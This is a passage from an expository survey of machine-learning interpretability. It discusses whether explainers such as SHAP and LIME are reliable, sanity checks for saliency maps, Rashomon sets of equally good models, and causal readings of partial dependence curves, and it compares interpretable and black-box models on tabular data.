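Agreement between explainers is limited evidence that an explanation is right, because they can share the same errors. SHAP and LIME, for example, can both make the model extrapolate. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that the two methods had the same top three features and called these "indisputably the core predictors". *XALIGN* (2026) more cautiously says that agreement makes a result less likely to be a quirk of one technique but does not prove that the relationship is correct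 or causal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more, in which case the agreement would partly reflect the training. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that someone can deliberately build a discriminatory model whose SHAP and LIME explanations both look harmless.

Before comparing two explainers, an analyst should run each one several times on the same predictions, because a difference between explainers means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of one. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained the same 120 predictions of a random forest several times and found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

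Data scientists have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants thought KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, they chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time. Reasons for choosing a method included its theory or recent publication, a match with the participant's intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by personal rules of thumb or do not know how to, represents 12 of the 14 people who said they had met the problem at work.

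### Changing the model

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network forgets everything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Make a saliency map for a trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer starting from the output, or in one layer only.
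3. Make a new map for the same image and measure how similar the two are.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that "cat" and "dog" meant nothing, and compared the maps with those from properly trained networks.

Some popular methods failed tests of whether their maps depend on the network being explained. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example using a picture of a bird. As the weights are made random, the plain gradient map, which shows how steeply the output changes with each pixel, changes a great deal. If the method multiplies the gradient by the image, the bird's outline remains visible throughout because the image is part of the calculation.

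Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because changing the weights would change the pattern.

Some researchers also object to treating failure as conclusive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map and a crude edge detector will both outline the object. They therefore built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps now highlighted whichever object determined the answer, and they differed clearly from the maps of a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes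 that failing the original test does not show that a method ignores the weights in general. The network's structure alone may produce a plausible map for that combination of method and task.

The original test compares a trained network with an untrained one, but users more often need to tell a sound model from a faulty one. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. One version of the data had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another on half of each, and a third had none. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. They had a 92% chance of giving a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat on similar test images, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

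How the network had been trained made little difference to the importance that five attribution methods gave to the watermark area of a test image. Training explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance, while whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use the network.

Two details qualify this result. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, so the scores could not show whether the watermark pushed a network toward "dog" or away from it. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose score on the test images fell from 90% to 87% when half of the images had one. Highlighting the watermark was therefore not entirely wrong, even for these networks. But because the maps highlighted it in both groups, an engineer could not use them to tell which networks had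 learned to classify by the watermark.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a similar check to tabular data, comparing explanations across a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. LIME tended to rank the same feature first for every model, while SHAP's top feature differed in 10–12% of the comparisons. The comparison cannot show whether SHAP is detecting real differences that LIME misses or adding noise when the models rely on the same feature, because the features each model relies on are not known.

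Patel made a smaller change to the forest's input, replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45–94%, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same but SHAP's score for age changed by more than it normally would between repeat runs. Some of this movement probably reflects real changes in the forest's probabilities rather than instability in SHAP. With three bands, the ages were wrong by 6.4 years on average, which could shift the probabilities without changing the predicted class. The ranking of the features hardly changed.

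### Whether people do better

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help its reader. To measure whether it helps, experimenters can randomly assign people to see the model's predictions with or without the explanation, then compare how well the two groups predict what the model will do or notice when the model is wrong.

Predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are different skills, and transparency does not guarantee either. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, participants could see every weight of a small network, but when an input changed, they predicted the new output no better than by guessing. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could leave people less able to detect and correct the models' mistakes. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand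 interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 70 of its 80 right answers and reject 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they are right 80 times. With merely persuasive explanations, they accept 78 of the right answers but reject only 2 of the wrong ones. They are still right 80 times, even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. A study therefore has to score people separately on the cases where the model is wrong.

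Even a careful user study measures how an explanation affects particular people doing a particular task, not whether it is correct. People can reach the right decision by luck after reading a false explanation, or be unable to use an accurate one because it is too detailed. Asking people which explanation they prefer is even weaker evidence of correctness, since participants in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose the one that matched their intuition.

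Experimenters can test correctness more directly by deliberately giving a network a known fault. They could show one group of people maps from Clark and colleagues' watermark-dependent networks, show another group maps from the networks without that fault, and ask both whether the network relies on the watermark. If the maps reveal that reliance correctly, only the first group should say yes. Clark and colleagues' measurements suggest that many people in both groups would say yes.

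## What an explanation of the model says about the world

An explainer can describe a model correctly and still mislead someone about the outcome the model predicts. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example from work by Caruana and colleagues on deaths from pneumonia. A rule-learning algorithm found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Existing policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, and the better treatment lowered their risk.

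If a doctor asks why the model predicted a low risk for a patient with pneumonia, "because she has asthma" may be correct. The same answer would be false if the doctor asked why the patient is in little danger, because asthma may make pneumonia much more dangerous for anyone who doesn't get intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could go home would put those with asthma at risk.

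Loftus, Bynum and colleagues write in their lecture slides, *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, that "explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world." Breiman made the same point about statistical models in 2001 and proposed predictive accuracy as the measure of how well a model imitates nature. The pneumonia example shows the limits of that measure, because the asthma rule predicts well for as long as the policy lasts, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

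Two main obstacles limit what we can learn about the world from a model. Other models may predict equally well using different features, and a feature may predict an outcome without causing it.

### Many equally good models

Suppose an analyst has 30 features and wants the best linear regression that uses only five. There are 142,506 sets of five to choose from, and according to Breiman many of them generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. He illustrated this with three equations whose errors are that close:

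- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

Only x₈ appears in more than one of the equations, so three analysts who each found a different one would give three different accounts of which variables matter.

Breiman saw the same thing in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three features, using different random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions, which had about equal test error but gave different pictures of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident.

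Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a measurement. They start with a class of models F, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above that of the reference model:

R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε}

They then measure how much each model relies on a feature by shuffling the feature, as in permutation importance, and dividing the error after shuffling by the error before. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that shuffling doubles it. The result for the whole set is a range from the lowest reliance of any model to the highest.

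Suppose the data record everyone's income twice, from a tax return and from a payslip, and the two figures always agree. The outcome is income plus some noise. A model that gives the tax figure a weight of w and the payslip figure a weight of 1 − w makes the same predictions whatever w is. If income has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, the model's reliance on the tax figure is 1 + 4w². This reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the payslip, 2 for one that uses both equally, and 5 for one that uses only the tax return. Each number correctly describes its model, and the data give no reason to prefer one model over another. A model with weights of 2 and −1 has a reliance of 17, so the top of the range depends on how large the analyst allows the weights to be.

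Fisher and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, training flexible models to predict the scores from five features. Among the models in the Rashomon set, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Some models can therefore predict the scores well without using race or sex, but none in this class can do so without the other three features. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap slightly.

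ProPublica's linear copy of COMPAS could not settle whether the score depends on race, partly because many other models might fit the scores about equally well. Fisher and colleagues' range is more informative, but it covers COMPAS only if their class of models includes one that predicts the scores well and relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Outsiders cannot check this while the COMPAS formula is secret.

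Models in a Rashomon set also share any gaps in the data. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, studied this with small decision trees that use the credit records of 10,459 people to predict who will repay. Every near-optimal tree relied on the strongest feature, the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. But the data leave out other features that probably matter, such as income.

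Their method treats the true relationship as a collection of models that use only the measured features, with one model for each value of the unmeasured ones. The analyst sets a limit on how badly any of these models could predict for the whole population, and the method widens the Rashomon set to include every model within that limit. The best tree was 71% accurate, and once the limit allowed 68%, the set included a model that ignored the External Risk Estimate. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the data cannot rule out a replacement, because it does not identify one.

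### When a partial dependence curve is a causal effect

Even if every good model used the same features, those features might not cause the outcome. People often read a partial dependence (PD) curve as showing what would happen if someone changed the feature in real life. Zhao and Hastie worked out when that reading is correct.

They noticed that the PD formula is identical to one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

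average outcome if someone sets x to v = average over C of E[outcome | x = v, C]

Here C stands for the other features. If the model's predictions are close to the true expected outcomes, the PD curve for x therefore shows the real effect of x, provided that C meets the back-door criterion. This has two parts:

1. Nothing in C is an effect of x, whether direct or indirect.
2. C blocks every back-door path, meaning every path of causal arrows that connects x to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into x.

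A back-door path usually comes from a common cause. In an example from *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, a patient's age affects both the choice of treatment and the result. Comparing patients of the same age blocks that path. But adding more features to C is not always safer. If a college admits people for either good grades or sporting talent, the two will tend to be less correlated among its students than among applicants. Holding admission fixed can therefore create a correlation between unrelated causes.

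An invented example from Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, contains one feature that meets the criterion and one that does not. Parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the second equation perfectly, so that it predicts F − P². Its PD curve for funding rises by 1 for each unit of funding. Income is not an effect of funding, and it is the only common cause of funding and salary, so the criterion holds. Raising funding by one unit would therefore raise the actual average salary by 1.

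The PD curve for income falls by 1 as income goes from 0 to 1. The criterion fails here because funding is an effect of income. If someone raised parental income from 0 to 1, average funding would rise by 2 and average salary by 2 − 1 = 1. The curve's slope has the wrong sign, even though the model is perfect and the curve describes it correctly.

The curve for funding would also be wrong if nobody had recorded income. Apart from noise, schools with funding of 0.25 have an income of 0.5 and a salary of 0, while schools with funding of 2 have an income of 1 and a salary of 1. A model that used only funding would therefore predict a salary increase of 1 for 1.75 extra units of funding, but that much funding actually raises salary by 1.75.

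With real data, the analyst has to argue that the criterion holds. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of tree ensemble to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block every back-door path. Under those assumptions, the PD curves show the effect of pollution on prices. Prices seemed insensitive to nitrogen oxides up to about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped. Zhao and Hastie say the drop may still come from an unmeasured common cause.

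The criterion fails for distance from the city's employment centres, because location affects many of the other features. Houses further out cost more in the raw data. With the other features held fixed, the predicted price fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people would pay more to live near the centres if all else were equal, but that central districts have drawbacks, perhaps more crime. Someone who took the PD curve as the full effect of distance would get the direction wrong.

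Better predictions cannot settle causal questions. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) states that the back-door criterion "cannot be verified or refuted from only observational data", so the analyst needs outside knowledge or an experiment. The causal conclusion can also depend on the choice of model. When Zhao and Hastie studied how a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, they argued that the partial dependence curve had a causal reading, but their three algorithms produced different trends.

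### Letting the other features respond

Causal dependence plots use outside knowledge to change the other features realistically. The analyst writes down a causal model of the features, such as an equation linking school funding to parental income. The analyst then computes the plot like a PD curve, but after each change to the chosen feature, uses the causal model to update the features it affects before running the black box.

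For the salary model, the plot for income follows 2P³ − P², up to a constant, which is the correct total effect. Loftus and colleagues also prove that a PD curve always shows a feature's direct effect on the prediction, which is the part that remains when the other features cannot respond. This result does not require the back-door criterion because it concerns the model's output, not the real outcome.

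The difference matters when a regulator checks a model for discrimination. If the model does not take race as an input, its PD curve for race is flat, even if race affects the predictions through income or address. A causal dependence plot can include those routes if the causal model does.

However, a wrong causal model gives a wrong plot. An analyst who is unsure which causal model is right can draw the curve under several and show how much it varies. The plot also reproduces the black box's mistakes. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the salary data, its direct curve for income rose even though the true direct effect is negative, probably because income and funding were so closely linked that the forest had few records in which one varied without the other.

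### White-box models have the same problems

Both obstacles can arise even when the model is not a black box. The pneumonia model consisted of rules, and Breiman's three equations are linear regressions with five features each. A person can read any one of these equations without learning that the other two exist.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading a single readable tree can be. It compares feature rankings based on the best tree of depth four with rankings based on at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a diabetes dataset, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.71, with about 86% of feature pairs in the same order. On the "bank" dataset, τ was −0.22, with about 39% of pairs in the same order, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised τ to 0.89 on the diabetes dataset and 0.64 on "bank".

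Correlated features cause similar trouble in linear models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal models, each using up to ten of the 1,000 features in a synthetic dataset. Features 599 and 600 had similar importance scores across the collection, which suggests that one could nearly always replace the other. A single model would typically need only one of them, so its reader might conclude that the other did not matter.

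Zhao and Hastie illustrate the second obstacle with a single-feature example. Suppose the hours a student works determine the grade, apart from some noise. A teacher who knows only the grades can use a linear regression to estimate the hours. The model is useful and completely transparent, and its weight for the grade is positive. But giving a student a few extra marks will not change how long the student worked.

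### Is opacity what limits understanding?

If a transparent model can mislead people about the world, opacity may not be the main problem. Sullivan argues this in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. In her view, understanding of a phenomenon is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan's first case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a chessboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated, even though no coin has to move merely because it is in a minority. The model is about as transparent as a model can be, and it showed how people's preferences could produce segregation. But she argues that it could not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers found evidence,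 years later, that such preferences influence where people move.

She then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- **Future illness.** A network called Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical problems. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not distinguish the patients. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link to the causes of disease remains uncertain.
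- **Sexual orientation.** A third network predicted people's orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

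The networks' inner workings are equally hard to follow, but people can learn much more from some networks than from others. Sullivan concludes that this difference comes from the evidence outside the model.

Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that the link between a model and the world matters, but weaker evidence that opacity makes no difference, because she varies the link while holding opacity roughly constant. To test the effect of opacity, she would have to compare a readable model with an opaque one when both have equally good supporting evidence.

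Schelling's model does work equally well with coins or with software whose code nobody has read, but the hidden details make no difference to the result. Everyone knows the important part, which is the rule for when a coin moves. In a neural network, the hidden part may be the pattern that researchers need to link to the world. Sullivan accepts that a model would provide very limited understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She replies that deep networks are not that opaque, because developers know how they trained the networks and can use tools such as saliency maps to see roughly what the networks respond to.

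That reply depends on the maps being reliable. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, attribution maps did not show which networks had learned to rely on a watermark. The same could happen with moles. Doctors know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but the network might instead respond to a ruler that dermatologists tend to place beside suspicious moles. Opacity can therefore cause link uncertainty, because researchers need to know what a model uses to know which link to test.

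Sullivan also considers whether the understanding comes entirely from the outside evidence. If clinical trials confirmed a pattern that Deep Patient had found, the network might have served only to suggest the idea. She answers that the model can still help to explain a patient's risk after the trials. Even if it were only a temporary tool, she adds, researchers could have benefited from it without knowing its inner workings. That is true if they can state the pattern clearly enough to test, which is easier with a readable model.

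The pneumonia model supports both sides. Nobody could have learned from the rule alone that asthma patients were going straight to intensive care, so transparency was not enough. But doctors could read the rule, which would have given them a reason to ask about hospital policy. In a large neural network, the same pattern could have gone unnoticed.

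## Whether a white-box model can replace the black box

If a white-box model predicts as well as the black box, nobody needs a post-hoc explainer, because people can read the model itself. Researchers have argued for decades about how often white-box models can predict that well. The answer depends mostly on the kind of data and on which white-box models they try.

### Breiman's error rates

Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. As part of his evidence, he compared random forests with single decision trees on ten datasets. The last column divides the tree's error by the forest's.

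| Dataset | Forest error | Tree error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.007% | 0.062% | 8.9 |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% | 3.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% | 2.8 |
| Ionosphere | 5.5% | 11.2% | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% | 2.0 |
| Satellite | 8.6% | 14.8% | 1.7 |
| DNA | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.6 |
| Soybean | 5.7% | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% | 1.4 |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% | 1.05 |

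The forest was more accurate every time, but the margin varied widely. The tree made nine more mistakes per 100 letters and about one more per 100 diabetes cases. The shuttle ratio is large only because both models were almost perfect. In 14,500 test records, the forest made about one mistake and the tree about nine. Breiman also compared forests with the results of an earlier project that had tested 18 methods. The forest ranked first on all four datasets he used, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works.

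All the single trees came from CART, an algorithm published by Breiman and colleagues in 1984 that picks splits greedily, one at a time. The table therefore shows that forests beat CART trees, but not how other white-box models would have done.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In her experience, simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of prior offences.

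Her best-known example is the three-test tree for predicting arrest. Its rates of true and false alarms in Broward County, Florida, are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors compared with the tree's three. The extra factors also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

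The COMPAS example is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is not a forest or a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and its secret formula may well be simple. Matching its accuracy shows that neither the secrecy nor the long questionnaire was necessary. Two studies Rudin cites support her better, since they found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

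Rudin's view came from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included dispatchers' free-text notes and records of electrical cables from the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. According to Rudin, this improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did. She gives no figure for the improvement, and cleaner data would presumably have helped a black box too. Still, the team might not have found the errors without a model the engineers could criticize.

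*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity where Rudin often does not. Rudin distinguishes noisy problems, in which cases with identical features can have different outcomes, from problems in which the features determine the outcome. Predicting how people will behave after release is noisy, because two people with the same criminal record may behave differently. Recognizing a chair in a photograph involves little noise, because the image determines the answer. Rudin argues that complex models have a large advantage only when there is little noise.

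Breiman's table roughly fits this explanation. The tree did much worse than the forest on letters, where the forest was rarely wrong, and almost as well on diabetes, where the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time. The glass data fit less well. The forest's error there was 22%, yet it was still clearly better than the tree, although that dataset has only 214 records.

Breiman had heard a similar objection at the time. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac told him that scorecards with 27 to 36 features all performed the same on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm, and points to a 2018 competition in which Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive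 model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect good simple models. It starts from the Rashomon set of nearly equally good models. With the role of noise that Rudin later added, the argument runs as follows:

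1. Noise makes it hard for any model to stand out, so many models have nearly the same error and the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large Rashomon set is likely to contain some complex model along with every model that differs from it only slightly.
3. If there is a simple model close to every complex one, at least one of those neighbours is simple.
4. That simple model is therefore about as accurate as the best complex one.

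For example, suppose the true relationship is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A decision tree with five leaves can approximate it with a five-step staircase that stays within 0.1 of the curve everywhere. If the outcomes are so noisy that errors of 0.1 hardly matter, the small tree is good enough. If errors have to stay below 0.001, the tree needs 500 leaves.

The argument assumes that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its measured error, and that the simple class contains a close match for each complex model. The second assumption can fail badly. For the example function, even the best additive model explains less than 0.2% of the variance.

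Semenova and colleagues also work out an idealized case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are nearly as good as the best, 526 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, but 5,156 are needed if only 0.1% are that good. They acknowledge that this case is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. Analysts also cannot check whether the real Rashomon set contains a simple model before looking for one, because that depends on errors in the whole population.

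They can get a hint, however, by running several different kinds of algorithm, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is more likely to be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### How modern white-box models work

Instead of picking splits greedily, newer algorithms search for the tree or rule list that minimizes a single score:

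share of training records misclassified + λ × size of the model

The size can be the number of leaves or rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 1% of the records to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but the algorithm can rule out most of them. In a dataset of 1,000 records, for instance, a rule that applies to only nine people can't correct ten mistakes, so the algorithm can ignore every list that contains it.

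An algorithm called CORELS used such shortcuts to find the three rules for predicting arrest. It found the list with the best possible score in less than a minute. Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. A full search can also find the four-leaf tree for the example function that greedy methods miss.

Finding a suitable white-box model still takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen white-box methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. For classification, no method was consistently the best, so an analyst may need to try several.

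The other main approach is to extend an additive model with a few pairwise terms:

prediction = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) + a few terms such as g₂₃(x₂, x₃)

A reader can view each single-feature function as a curve and each pairwise term as a coloured grid. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It builds each curve from many small trees that use only that feature, then adds the pairs that most improve the fit. To explain a prediction, a person looks up each term's value and adds the values. One curve for 0.2x₁ and one grid that gives 5x₂ or −5x₂ depending on x₃ are enough to reproduce the example function exactly.

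EBMs leave out interactions among three or more features. Suppose an outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing any two of the features reveals nothing about the outcome, so an EBM trained in the usual way would predict a probability of 50% for every case. A decision tree with eight leaves, one for each combination, would always be right. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes lower performance on data dominated by such interactions as the trade-off of using additive models.

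EBMs are also long. A model with 37 features has 37 curves as well as the grids. Each part is clear, but few people could hold the whole model in mind.

A readable model may also be only one of several good ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different algorithms can learn contradictory additive models that are equally accurate, and that models using only a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. In rule lists, this can happen because of the penalty λ. If each rule must correct at least 1% of the records, the algorithm will never add a rule for a group that makes up 0.5% of them, however badly the model predicts for that group.

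### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Since Rudin wrote her first paper, developers have produced a stronger kind of black box for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. They train a neural network on many artificial datasets. A user then gives the network a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. The best-known example is TabPFN. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the model's workings opaque.

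Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 datasets, which they had selected by hand from 1,053. Pretrained networks did best on small datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports October 2026 results for 41 methods on a larger collection, with 98 classification datasets and 44 regression datasets (those with numerical outcomes). The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss:

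| Method | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |

In classification, the linear model had an expected win rate of 48% against the random forest but only about 7% against the leading pretrained network. It did worse against both in regression.

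Elo ratings are based on wins and ignore margins, so they exaggerate differences that are small but consistent. Linear models are the only white-box models among the 41 methods. The ratings therefore show that linear models are no longer competitive with the best black boxes on typical data, but not how an EBM or an optimal tree would compare.

Other studies indicate how large the margins are, though they mostly compare one black box with another. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree method XGBoost. A newer version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). But TabPFN scored about 0.03 lower than XGBoost on two intensive-care datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026).

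These results count against Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks have not "made a dent" in many noisy problems. Loan default is a noisy problem, and pretrained networks now predict it slightly but consistently better than boosted trees. Testing her broader claim, that a white-box model can come close, requires a direct comparison.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues provide one in their heart-attack study. They trained ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

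With 37 features, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best model, a pretrained network called TabICL, scored 0.8440, which means TabICL ordered one more pair correctly in every thousand. CatBoost scored 0.8439, a random forest 0.8407 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. Before the study, the researchers had decided to accept a loss of at most 0.005, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. The EBM also made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. When the researchers applied the models unchanged to the following year's survey, the scores moved by no more than 0.002.

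The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. An earlier set of 39 features included a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which can result from a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

With a single screening cut-off, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. The researchers could read the model's pairwise terms and see that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. They reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even for XGBoost, so reducing the gap did not require a white-box model.

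This is strong evidence for one noisy problem, but it is an easy case by the rule of thumb about Rashomon sets, since even logistic regression was within 0.0035 of the best score. Differences can be larger on other data. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes a breast-cancer dataset on which logistic regression scored 0.852, better than a random forest (0.820) and CatBoost (0.830) but clearly below a pretrained network (0.885).

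A black box may also help build a white-box model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that takes in a dataset and outputs the curves of an additive model. People can read and test the resulting model, even though they can't easily follow how the network chose the curves.

### Images and language

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language, where no white-box model comes close. The main obstacle is the features, since a short rule about age can be useful, but one about a single pixel is almost worthless because the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. Even on Breiman's handwritten digits, which have only 256 pixels each, the single tree misclassified 17.1%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed for the task.

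Some researchers therefore let a network process the image but make its last step readable. Rudin describes a prototype network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The weighted similarities determine the prediction, so they are part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. However, the network also learns what counts as similar. A user can see that it matched two heads, but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or lighting.

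A concept bottleneck gives names to a network's intermediate results. The network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint in a knee X-ray. A simple model then makes the prediction from those estimates alone. Suppose this model grades arthritis as 2 × spurs + 1 × narrowing. If the network estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, the grade is 2.0. A doctor who can see that there are no spurs can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.2.

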